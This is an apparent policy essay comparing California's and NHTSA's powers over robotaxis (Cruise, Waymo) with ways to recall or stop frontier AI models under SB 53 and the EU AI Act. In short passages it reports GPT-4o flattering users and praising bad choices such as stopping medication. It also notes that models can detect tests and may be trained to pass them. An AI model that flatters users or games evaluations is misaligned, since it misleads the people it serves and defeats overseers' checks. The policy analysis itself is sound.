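The suspension had no end date. The DMV told Cruise what steps to take and said it would reinstate the permits only after Cruise had completed them to the department's satisfaction. Cruise never met that condition. General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work (the Assembly's paper puts the announcement in October). The service had formally ended by February 2025, though General Motors still uses the technology in Super Cruise, its driver-assistance system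 for private cars.

Cruise went more than a year without a driverless permit in its home state, which probably made the business harder to defend. But the DMV's order applied only in California, and the company also faced a recall and federal penalties, so Cruise's closure can't be attributed to the DMV alone.

### Safety and candor

The DMV based the suspension on both safety and candor. Section 228.20(b)(6) concerns how the cars drove, and section 228.20(b)(3) concerns what the company told the DMV. The two testing provisions could cover either, because dragging an injured person is an unreasonable risk, and an omission that leaves the DMV unaware that the cars might do it again is arguably one too.

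The dates don't show how much each reason mattered. Cruise kept operating for three weeks after the crash, and the DMV suspended its permits eleven days after it got the full footage. The DMV may have acted mainly because the footage had been missing, but the footage also gave it new information about safety. Until then, the crash had looked like one in which a car braked hard but failed to avoid a person whom someone else had thrown in front of it. The full footage showed that the car's response to the collision had put the victim in more danger.

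Either ground would have been legally enough, so Cruise could have lost its permits even if it had shown the whole video on the first day. It is less certain that the DMV would have gone that far. In August it had responded to a collision with a fire truck by negotiating a limit with Cruise. Doing so again after October 2 would have required the DMV to trust what Cruise said about its cars, and by October 24 it had good reason not to. The dragging alone would probably have led to some action, and the alleged concealment probably made a complete, open-ended suspension much more likely.

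A company's honesty matters so much because the DMV relies on companies for most of its evidence. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), which explains the proposals that became the 2026 rules, describes the state's approach as a "self-certification model". A company can demonstrate a software fix by running the car through the same situation again, but there is no equivalent test for whether it will be honest about the next crash.

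Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can still suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information. It can now also act, with 30 days' notice, against incorrect or misleading information in any submission, including routine data reports and answers to the DMV's questions.

### Why all-or-nothing suspension was awkward

Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could choose which of a company's permits to suspend, as it did when it let Cruise keep testing with safety drivers. But it could not limit what a company did under a permit that remained in force. For example, it could not order a company to stay out of downtown after a few of its robotaxis blocked fire engines there.

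Suspending Cruise's driverless permit in August 2023 would have shut down its whole driverless service because of a handful of incidents, in the same month that another state agency had approved its expansion. The DMV made a deal instead, but a deal requires the company's agreement and involves no formal finding that anything was wrong. If Cruise had put all its cars back on the street a month later, the DMV would again have had to choose between suspending the permit and negotiating a deal.

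Giving the DMV milder tools seems better on balance than leaving it with no formal response to anything short of an emergency, especially since it has kept the power to suspend. The change may still have drawbacks. Cruise probably agreed to halve its fleet because the alternative was so much worse, and a company that risks only a limit on its hours might bargain harder. A regulator with milder tools might also keep restricting a service that it ought to stop.

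### The rules of April 28, 2026

The DMV published a first draft of the new rules in August 2024 and revised its formal proposal twice after public comments. It adopted the final rules two and a half years after the Cruise suspension.

The main change for enforcement is the operational restriction. The DMV can limit the fleet, area, road types, hours or weather, or require a test driver or support staff in the car. The list isn't exhaustive, and *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the California DMV's announcement of the rules, also mentions limits on speed. Some of these restrictions are mild, but requiring a driver in every car would remove most of the commercial point of a robotaxi and could hurt a company almost as much as a suspension.

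A restriction can follow the ordinary 30-day procedure, or it can take effect at once if the DMV finds an "imminent hazard". The DMV must now also find an imminent hazard to suspend a permit immediately based on how the cars perform. This standard replaced the broader one used against Cruise, which required only that the vehicles were "not safe for the public's operation". The change may have narrowed the fast route, because a car can be unsafe in a way that will take months to hurt anyone. The DMV would then have to give notice and wait. The provision on immediate restrictions of deployment permits refers to a hazard from "testing" rather than deployment. A company might try to exploit that wording in a dispute, but it would probably fail because a neighboring provision covers hazards from deployment.

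To get a restriction lifted, the company submits data describing how it has dealt with the problem. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied with the fix, but the provision sets no deadline for that decision, so it doesn't protect the company from delay.

The new rules also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe for its intended use. The company must address what happens when components fail, whether the system is safe when everything works as designed, and the risks of machine learning, cybersecurity and day-to-day operations. Covington counts 14 safety areas. The DMV may bring in outside experts to review the case. NHTSA, by comparison, has only encouraged companies to publish voluntary safety assessments, which it neither approves nor comments on.

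Companies objected that the requirement went beyond the industry's own definition of a safety case. The DMV rejected the objection but made some concessions on the details. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, no single safety standard exists for automated driving, so companies may choose their methods as long as they explain them. They describe how their evidence supports the safety case but don't have to submit all of it. This is a sensible way to regulate a technology that lacks settled standards, but it relies heavily on the DMV's ability to spot a weak argument.

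The DMV says it also plans to consult the safety case when it reviews incidents on the road. For example, if a company has argued in its safety case that its cars recognize closed lanes, and three of them then drive into a closure, the DMV can ask which part of the argument was wrong.

Notices of noncompliance, the robotaxi equivalent of traffic tickets, began on July 1, 2026, according to the regulation and Covington, although the Assembly's paper gives January 1. An officer who issues a notice without stopping the car, for example after seeing it run a red light, must send the DMV a copy within 72 hours, though the Assembly's paper suggests police don't have to. A notice carries no fine, but the DMV can demand information after a single one and can suspend the permit if the operator ignores the demand.

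AB 1777, a 2024 state law that the new rules put into effect, lets local emergency officials close an area to a company's cars during an emergency by sending the company an electronic message. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. If a car enters anyway, California can restrict or suspend the company's permit. This power is much narrower than the control over expansion that San Francisco had wanted, but it directly addresses robotaxis getting in the way of fire crews.

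### Waymo's removal from the freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On May 18, 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones, and the company paused freeway trips in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami. It filed a recall in June and changed its software. By July 29, its cars were returning to the freeways (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

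The fix did not prevent further incidents. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get past a California Highway Patrol traffic break, in which patrol vehicles slow all the traffic behind them. In a widely shared video, an officer swerves in front of the car to make it slow down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

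The DMV's order took effect on November 11 and became public on November 17. It restricts Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits and covers every freeway in the state, although both November incidents happened in the Bay Area. The DMV found an "imminent hazard" because Waymo's vehicles had made "recurring incursions" into "active construction zones", where people and equipment are present. A department spokesman told KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) that the traffic break also contributed to the decision, but the formal finding is based on the construction zones.

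The DMV's case depends largely on the word "recurring", because nobody was hurt in November and a single wrong turn into an empty closure might not have seemed imminently hazardous. The DMV stressed that the cars had done this before and that "prior restrictions and corrective actions" had failed to stop it. Those earlier restrictions were probably informal or Waymo's own, because the Assembly's June paper counts only two DMV actions against any company since California first allowed autonomous vehicles, and neither involved Waymo.

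To get its cars back on the freeway, Waymo has to provide evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. This requires more than a patch for the closure on Route 101. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) adds that the restriction will stay if the DMV finds remaining deficiencies or new information shows that freeway driving is still an imminent hazard. In the summer, Waymo seems to have decided for itself when its software was ready, but now the DMV has to agree.

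Waymo can still collect the evidence it needs, because the order applies to cars without a driver. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company plans to keep testing on freeways with a "trained autonomous specialist" on board. Waymo also keeps most of its business because its rides on surface streets continue, though passengers whose routes would have used a freeway may have longer trips. Cruise, by contrast, immediately lost its whole driverless service.

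The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin while it reviewed its performance. The company said it did this for safety, which may well be true. It would also have had difficulty explaining to regulators and passengers in Arizona why software treated as an imminent hazard in California was safe there. When a company uses similar software everywhere, one state's order can therefore affect its service in other states, but only for as long as the company chooses.

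In its reply, Waymo pointed to the lack of injuries, called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said it was working with the DMV to resume freeway service. In earlier disputes, the company has also cited its overall safety record. It claims that its cars, when driving with no human driver, have had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human-driven vehicles over the same distance.

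Those impressive figures don't address the DMV's finding, because they are averages over all of Waymo's driverless miles, and the company had offered public freeway rides for only about a year, with a long break in the middle. A car can be much safer than a human driver on ordinary streets and still be bad at recognizing a closed lane. The lack of injuries isn't very reassuring either, since a car that drives into a work zone could eventually hit someone standing there.

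Waymo's record is more relevant to the harm the order could do. Some passengers who can't take a robotaxi on the freeway will go in a human-driven car instead. If Waymo's cars are safer on freeways overall than human drivers, even with the construction-zone problem, the restriction could lead to more injuries than it prevents. The rules don't require the DMV to make this comparison before it finds an imminent hazard. One reason not to require it is that the DMV couldn't act in an emergency if it had to finish a full statistical study first. But the comparison should matter more the longer the restriction lasts.

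### How far the power reaches

California has strong power to stop robotaxis but has rarely used it. The Assembly's paper lists actions against only Cruise and Pony.ai before Waymo. Pony.ai was a smaller company testing its cars in the state. In October 2021 one of its test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV swiftly withdrew the company's permit. NHTSA later traced the crash to tiny rounding errors that the software misread as a mismatch in the car's location. The driving system shut itself off, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code right after the crash, and NHTSA accepted the fix for the three cars affected.

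The DMV let Pony.ai resume testing by late 2022, but only with a safety driver. It suspended the company a second time, apparently for letting people with safety violations work as test drivers, and then reinstated it. Pony.ai has since moved its operations out of California. The DMV was willing to act quickly in this case even though the damage was slight. But this was a much easier decision than suspending Cruise or Waymo, because stopping a test program doesn't take away a service that thousands of passengers use.

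Two cases in more than a decade could mean that the companies were mostly safe, that suspension was too drastic to use, or that the DMV didn't hear about many problems. The cars that stalled in traffic in 2023 are evidence for the second and third explanations. The DMV may use its milder powers more often, since the Waymo order came less than seven months after it gained them, but a single order is weak evidence.

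California's power also depends on the federal government not overriding it. Federal vehicle-safety law prevents states from setting their own standards for an aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard already covers. Covington warns that this might preempt, or override, some of California's new design requirements, such as the two-way voice link for emergency responders and the visual indicator that shows when the driving system is on.

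The freeway restriction looks safer from this challenge, because states have traditionally decided who may drive on which roads. A company could still argue that the DMV indirectly regulates performance when it demands proof that the software can handle a construction zone. That argument would be much stronger if NHTSA adopted its own standard for how driving software must behave there.

Covington reports that the California Teamsters have vowed legal action against the April rules and that leading state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn or negate them. The Teamsters probably object to driverless trucks, since the union backed an earlier bill, vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom, that would have required human operators in heavy vehicles. A successful lawsuit over trucks might not affect robotaxis.

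If Congress barred states from requiring permits, the DMV could no longer suspend a robotaxi service or bar it from freeways. NHTSA doesn't issue operating permits, so a recall would be the main way to force a change after an incident unless Congress also gave the agency new powers.

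## Recalls: correcting driving software, and what recalling a model would mean

A recall is the federal counterpart to California's permit powers. It applies in every state and is meant to correct problems. NHTSA can't use a recall to take a fleet off the road immediately, and the company usually decides when the recall begins and what the fix is. But the process gives the agency a formal way to check whether the fix worked, which SB 53 doesn't give anyone for frontier models.

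### The duty to fix a defect

Congress passed the vehicle safety law in 1966 and strengthened its recall provisions in 1974, long before driving software was in use. Under 49 U.S.C. § 30118, *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a recall can start in two ways. A manufacturer must notify NHTSA and the vehicles' owners if it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect is related to safety. The Secretary of Transportation, who delegates this job to NHTSA, can also decide that a defect exists and order the manufacturer to act.

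The U.S. Code defines motor vehicle safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury in an accident. Congress never said how much risk is unreasonable. A federal appeals court partly answered that question in 1975, in a case about the wheels on some General Motors pickup trucks. It held that the government can prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures, without explaining what caused them. That helps regulators with driving software, because engineers can't always say why a neural network misread a row of traffic cones.

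Once a recall starts, the manufacturer must describe the defect, evaluate the risk and give the earliest date on which it will have a remedy. Under the U.S. Code, NHTSA may reject that date. The remedy is free for the owner. Under section 30120 of the Code, *Remedies for defects and noncompliance*, the manufacturer chooses whether to repair the vehicle, replace it or refund the price minus depreciation. It then reports on its progress every quarter for two years and once a year for three more.

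### From a news story to a federal order

NHTSA needs very little evidence to open an investigation. The usual first stage is a preliminary evaluation, and in November 2026 the agency opened one after five reports that magnetic clips on a child car seat had broken into small pieces. The next stage is an engineering analysis, which assesses how widespread and serious a problem is. On the same day, NHTSA opened one into Honda and Acura vehicles whose engines failed to restart after an automatic stop. By then it had received 701 complaints. Anyone can also petition for an investigation, and the agency must grant or deny the petition.

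The investigation of Waymo and school buses began with news coverage of one car in Georgia that drove across the front of a stopped bus, near students who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives "Media Reports" as the prompt for the preliminary evaluation the agency opened on October 17, 2025. On December 3 the agency sent Waymo twelve requests, listed in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, and it asked for video starting at least 30 seconds before each possible violation, renderings of the path the software had planned, and documents on how Waymo decides to ground its fleet. A company that doesn't answer fully risks the same daily fines as one that fails to report a crash.

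If the evidence points to a defect and the company won't recall its vehicles, NHTSA can try to force a recall. The agency makes an initial decision, gives the company the information behind it and publishes a notice in the Federal Register. The company can then argue that there is no defect or that the defect doesn't affect safety, and any other interested person can comment. NHTSA can make a final decision only after that, and can then order the company to notify owners and fix the vehicles.

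The company can still fight the order in federal court. Under *49 USC 30121*, NHTSA may meanwhile require a provisional notice telling owners that the government has found a defect and that the manufacturer disputes it. The government can lose such a case. In 1983 it sued General Motors to force a recall of the company's X-body cars, claiming that their rear brakes locked too early. It lost in 1987 and lost its appeal in 1988.

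### Why companies file almost every recall

Manufacturers file nearly all recalls themselves, and the law encourages them to. A company that refuses to file has to dispute publicly whether its product is dangerous, and it risks penalties for reporting a known defect too late. If it files, it can describe the defect in its own words and choose the remedy, and NHTSA avoids years of litigation that it might lose.

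The agency can also make its expectations fairly plain. After the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether the company had developed a software fix and, if so, "does Waymo plan to file a recall for the fix?" A company that gets this question from an agency with subpoena-like powers and an open investigation knows that the agency wants a recall. It's hard to say how much the message mattered, because Waymo had begun its own analysis of the risk on October 30.

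Calling these recalls voluntary is a little misleading, because a company must by law report a safety defect once it decides that it has one. But the company has some freedom over when it decides. Waymo decided on October 30 to send out a software change for the school-bus problem, and its Safety Board decided on December 2 to conduct a recall.

### Why NHTSA can't quickly ground a fleet

The recall statute lets NHTSA order notification and a remedy, but only after the company has had a chance to respond. It doesn't let the agency suspend anyone's right to drive in the meantime, and NHTSA has no permit to withdraw. The government can ask a court for an injunction, but the agency must have evidence ready to persuade a judge.

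In 2014 the Department of Transportation asked Congress to give NHTSA "imminent hazard" authority, which would have let it act much faster on dangerous vehicles. Congress left this out of the transportation law it passed the next year. The request predated commercial robotaxis, so the refusal is little evidence of how lawmakers viewed them. But it left NHTSA, which has decades of experience with vehicle defects, without a power that California's DMV has used against Waymo.

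The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving while students were getting on and off buses. Topka asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo announced the recall on December 5 but said it wouldn't suspend service, because it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). NHTSA had no quick way to overrule that judgment, even though it was already investigating whether the cars were safe around children.

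### Recalling software on a fleet the company owns

Recall law assumes that the manufacturer has sold its vehicles to other people. The company finds the owners through state registration records and writes to them, but some never bring the car in. Waymo owns every affected vehicle and sends the fix over the air, so it has no outside owners or dealers to notify and doesn't depend on owners to bring cars in. The choice between repair, replacement and refund also matters very little, because Waymo would be refunding itself.

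Waymo recalls the driving system and keeps the cars themselves on the road. The company has filed eight recalls since 2024:

| Filed | Vehicles | Problem | Fix at the time of filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Misjudging the path of a towed vehicle | Already installed |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hitting poles and similar objects | Already installed |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | Already installed |
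| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving on before a school bus had finished its stop | Already installed |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Entering flooded lanes on faster roads | Interim limits on where and when cars drive |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | In development; installed by June 29 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | In development; no freeway driving |
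| November 2026 | 4,488 | Responding badly to manual traffic control | Already installed |

In five of the eight cases, the recall formally recorded a repair that Waymo had already made. Such a recall does not get the fix onto the cars sooner, but it is useful because the company has to tell the government exactly what went wrong, which software was affected and when the last car got the update. NHTSA can test those claims later.

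Cruise issued its best-known recall in November 2023, about two weeks after the DMV suspended its permits. It covered 950 vehicles whose software could respond to certain collisions by pulling over when the car should have stayed still. That fault had caused the dragging in San Francisco. Cruise had already stopped all its driverless service, so the recall didn't take the cars off the road, but it did require Cruise to fix them before they could return anywhere in the country. Cruise also recalled 80 vehicles in 2022 over left turns, 300 in April 2023 after a car ran into the back of a bus, and 1,194 in August 2024 over unexpected hard braking.

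Cruise estimated that without the new software, a similar crash with a serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had driven only about 5 million miles by then. Nobody could have confirmed the fix by returning the cars to the street and monitoring whether they dragged another pedestrian, even if that had been acceptable. For faults this rare, a regulator has to rely on simulation and closed-course tests, most of which the company runs.

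### When there is no final fix

Some of Waymo's 2026 recalls relied on limits the company put on its own cars. On April 20 an empty Waymo detected floodwater on a 40-mph road and slowed down but still drove in. That day the company stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a higher flood risk. Those limits were the only remedy it could offer when it filed a recall in May, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA accepted the filing but told the company to submit an amended report describing the final remedy.

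The interim remedy closely resembles an operational restriction from the DMV, except that Waymo chose the terms and could presumably loosen them without asking NHTSA first, as long as it accurately told the agency what it had done.

The construction-zone recall shows the risk in leaving this choice to the company. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cars in Phoenix that drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on April 11 and 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered an active construction zone. The software had either failed to recognize the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on June 8 it decided to issue a recall.

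Waymo reported the recall on June 12. It had not yet finished a remedy, according to NHTSA's acknowledgment of the filing, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo began installing new software on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25. By June 29 every driverless car had the update, which was meant to help cars recognize construction zones better and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone by mistake.

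The repair was fast, but it didn't last. Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The company filed a new recall on November 19, eight days after the California DMV's freeway order took effect. Rivers reports that this recall and the other one filed that day each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. Waymo attributes the closed-lane problem to "unusual circumstances", but eleven incidents in six weeks suggest the circumstances were not that unusual.

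The other November recall concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. A Waymo had followed an officer's directions, then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision occurred. Waymo finished the software update for this recall on November 6. It was still working on a remedy for the closed freeway lanes, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported.

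### The school-bus fix as a test

The school-bus case gave NHTSA its best chance to see whether the recall process works on driving software. Waymo had designed its cars not to get in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, when a car had properly stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes treated it as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

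The fix made the software prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over not blocking anyone. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 cars between November 5 and 17, 2025. A carmaker that had to wait for owners to visit a dealership could not have done this as quickly.

But the cars kept passing buses after the fix. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026, about two months later. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's scope or remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to an entry in the online registry The Machine Record. NHTSA wrote in its opening statement that "a majority of the incidents occurred after the November 17, 2025 remedy date."

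These numbers show that the recall didn't solve the problem, but they don't quite prove that the update achieved nothing. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and NHTSA opened the query almost a year after the fix. Waymo's fleet also grew in that time. Most of the incidents could therefore have come after the update even if it had halved the rate of violations. A fair test would compare violations per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the update, which is presumably why NHTSA had asked for the number of encounters. The later incidents may also have had other causes, which the agency says it wants to identify.

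The recall had mixed results as a regulatory tool. Because Waymo had filed it, NHTSA had a precise, dated claim of a remedy to check, and it found reason to doubt that claim. If the fix proves inadequate, the agency can press for another recall or hold a hearing and order specific action. A recall can distribute software quickly, but establishing that the software works can take longer. NHTSA took nearly a year to open the query, and the cars kept driving near schools in the meantime.

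### What would count as a defective model

A recall of a frontier model would need a legal definition of a defect. For cars, the traffic code often provides a usable standard. A Waymo that passes a school bus with flashing red lights has broken the law, whatever its average safety record. Models answer questions about medicine, write software and act on other people's computers, and no single legal code covers all of these uses.

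The 1975 ruling on General Motors would still be a reasonable place to start. A regulator could show that a model fails in a dangerous way a significant number of times, without having to explain what happened inside it. Deciding what number is significant would be difficult. A fault that appears in one message out of a million would occur about a thousand times a day in a service that handles a billion messages daily. Most of these failures might be harmless, but one might help somebody build a weapon.

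Misuse is harder to fit into a definition of a defect. The same court said a vehicle can be defective because of failures that result from foreseeable abuse by its owner. If lawmakers applied that idea directly to models, almost every frontier model would be defective, since determined users regularly get around the safeguards. Excluding misuse altogether would leave out many of the most serious harms. A workable definition would probably have to combine how severe the harm could be with how easily an ordinary user could cause it.

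Lawmakers could instead define a model as defective if it exceeds the risk limits in its developer's own published framework. This would be much easier to enforce, and SB 53 already requires large developers to publish such frameworks. But it would reward companies for promising little, because a developer with strict limits could face a recall for behavior that a competitor with vague limits could ignore.

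### Which product, and which fix

A recall also requires a clearly defined product. Waymo could trace the school-bus fault to driverless software released on or after August 20, 2025, and before November 5. Frontier developers also track model versions, so they may be able to do the same. But the model is only one part of what people use. The developer adds standing instructions, filters and access to tools, and business customers may add their own.

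The fault may be in any of these parts. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. The company said the cause was a change to the code around the chatbot, not the underlying model. The change had been live for 16 hours. A recall that applied only to model weights would not have covered that code, so the legal definition of the product would have to include the whole service.

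Checking whether a fix worked could be the hardest step. The Waymo case involved a single behavior in a recognizable situation, and the first fix still seems to have fallen short. Retraining a model to stop one kind of dangerous answer may leave similar answers intact or create new problems. A regulator could run test questions before and after retraining, but a developer could train its model to pass them, and some models can detect when they are being tested. The regulator would need private tests, evidence from real use, and staff who could interpret both.

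Restoring an earlier version avoids part of this problem, because the developer already knows a good deal about how that version behaves. But if every recent version has the same fault, the developer has no safe version to restore and can only limit the service, as Waymo did with flooded roads.

### A rollback that no regulator ordered

Developers can withdraw a hosted model, meaning one that runs on computers they control. Users send requests and get answers but never receive the weights. If the developer replaces the model on its servers, every user gets the replacement, much as every Waymo gets the next software release. This is still true when the developer rents the computers from a cloud company, provided the developer controls which version they run.

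OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. It had finished releasing the update on April 25, and users soon noticed that the new version flattered them and praised bad ideas. In widely shared examples, it congratulated people for stopping their medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI said the full rollback took about 24 hours.

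As with Waymo's school-bus problem, a change intended as an improvement disrupted behavior that had been acceptable. OpenAI said it had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Waymo's engineers had changed how their cars made predictions, which unexpectedly changed how the cars behaved around buses.

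OpenAI was considerably faster, starting the rollback three days after finishing the release, whereas Waymo began installing its fix more than six weeks after the first known school-bus incident. No regulator ordered the rollback or had to approve it. So frontier developers can correct a model quickly, and they sometimes do so without a legal duty.

OpenAI's rollback had none of the oversight that follows a recall. The company published a fairly candid explanation, admitting that some expert testers had felt something was slightly off before the release. But it had no duty to publish anything, define the defect, file progress reports or prove to an outside agency that the restored version was better, and no agency could open a recall query if the flattery returned.

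It also had strong commercial reasons to act, because millions of people could see the problem and many were making fun of it. A company has less reason to withdraw a model if users can't see the fault or if they enjoy it. A model with a dangerous capability that only a few people know how to exploit could easily stay in service while the developer debates whether the capability matters.

### Published weights

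A recall can't retrieve published model weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's servers, and can copy it or remove its safeguards. The developer can take down its own download page and release a corrected version, but it can't delete the old copies or make their owners switch.

In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them online for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown requests, but by then too many people had copies for it to recover them all. A developer whose weights were stolen would have the same problem, even if it had intended to offer the model only as a hosted service.

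Ordinary car recalls have a milder version of this problem. An owner can ignore the recall letter, but NHTSA can have the manufacturer send another one, and the car still has a registration number and a physical location. Published models have no register of owners. People also train modified versions and share them under new names, so a notice about the original might not reach someone using a faulty version derived from it.

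The EU's AI Act allows for the recall of general-purpose models, but there is no technical way to retrieve published weights that people have already downloaded. An authority could realistically require the developer to stop distributing the model, warn known users and offer a corrected version. It could also ask cloud companies and model-sharing sites to remove copies. These steps would help businesses that want safe software and would probably make the model less convenient to misuse. They would do little to stop a criminal who had already saved a copy, so the decision to publish the weights matters much more than any later recall.

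## Orders to stop or change a frontier model

OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update voluntarily, and no American regulator could have quickly forced it to. Among the authorities that supervise American frontier developers, the EU's AI Office now comes closest to that power. Other authorities have mostly had to go to court or use laws on other subjects, such as privacy or obscene images. China is an exception, because its 2023 rules for public chatbots let regulators suspend a service whose provider won't correct a violation.

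### From a question to a withdrawal

The AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, three powers over companies that provide general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office handles most of this work. The conditions below come from the Commission's text of *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | What it can request |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | To check whether a company complies with the Act, or to help the Act's scientific panel do its job | Technical documentation and any other necessary information |
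| Evaluation (Article 92) | When that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Access to the model, including source code |
| Measures (Article 93) | "Where necessary and appropriate" | Compliance, risk mitigation, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |

A systemic risk comes from the most capable models and could do large-scale damage across the EU. The Commission can request mitigation of such a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 doesn't attach that condition to withdrawal or recall, even though they are more drastic. The Commission would probably want an evaluation first anyway, since it might have to defend a recall in court.

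The Commission can fine a company that ignores its request up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual revenue, so these powers are stronger than the word "request" suggests. But the Commission can't switch off a model itself, so a company willing to pay the fine could keep its model running for a while. A robotaxi operator that ignored a suspension would be driving illegally on every trip, and the police could stop its cars.

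The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before using any of these powers. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition cases in which companies offer remedies without a formal finding against them. The process also resembles the deal that halved Cruise's fleet in 2023, but California's DMV had no similar way to make Cruise's promise binding.

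The European Commission can evaluate more than the public version of a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Commission request the model's weights, the computers that host it and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do. The developer then shouldn't know what the tests were, which makes it harder to train a model to pass them.

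Someone still has to design good tests, and only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The office can appoint outside experts to help, including members of the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, whose 60 specialists can also alert the office to systemic risks.

The fault may lie in the filters or instructions around a model rather than in its weights, as it did with Grok in July 2025. Amendments made in 2026, usually called the Omnibus, partly deal with this. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 75*, the AI Office is now the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, which should include ChatGPT. The Office must notify the national authority before it restricts, withdraws or recalls such a system in that country. A national authority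 that suspects a violation can ask the Office to intervene, and the Office must answer within four months.

### Hearings and emergencies

A company normally gets to respond before it has to withdraw a model. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, a law firm's guide to that article of the EU AI Act, points to the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. An authority must state its exact grounds and usually give the company at least ten working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent, the authority can act first and hear the company afterwards. The company can also ask the EU courts to annul a decision, but the decision stays in force unless the court suspends it.

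The company has more protections when the Commission is considering a fine. It gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings in writing. It can see the documents cited in those findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the evidence without redactions.

The Commission can also order interim measures before opening such a case, including keeping a model off the market. It must first find prima facie, based on an initial look at the evidence, that the company has broken the Act. There must also be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

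This is the nearest equivalent to the DMV's immediate suspension of a permit, but the DMV can act on an imminent hazard even if the company has followed every rule. If a frontier model turned out to be dangerous even though its developer had done all the assessments the Act requires, the Commission might struggle to find the infringement it needs in order to act.

The emergency power also looks open to legal challenge. Articles 91 to 93 don't mention interim measures, which the Commission introduced in a regulation meant to set "detailed arrangements" for powers the Act had already granted. A company that suddenly lost the European market would have a strong incentive to argue that the Commission had given itself a new power.

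### What the Commission has used so far

The three main powers took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. The Omnibus didn't move that date, but it postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those in regulated products, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains. The regulation that contains the emergency power came into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

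The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal technical discussions as "a first tool of choice". But the AI Office was quick to make formal requests for information, sending the first ones on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

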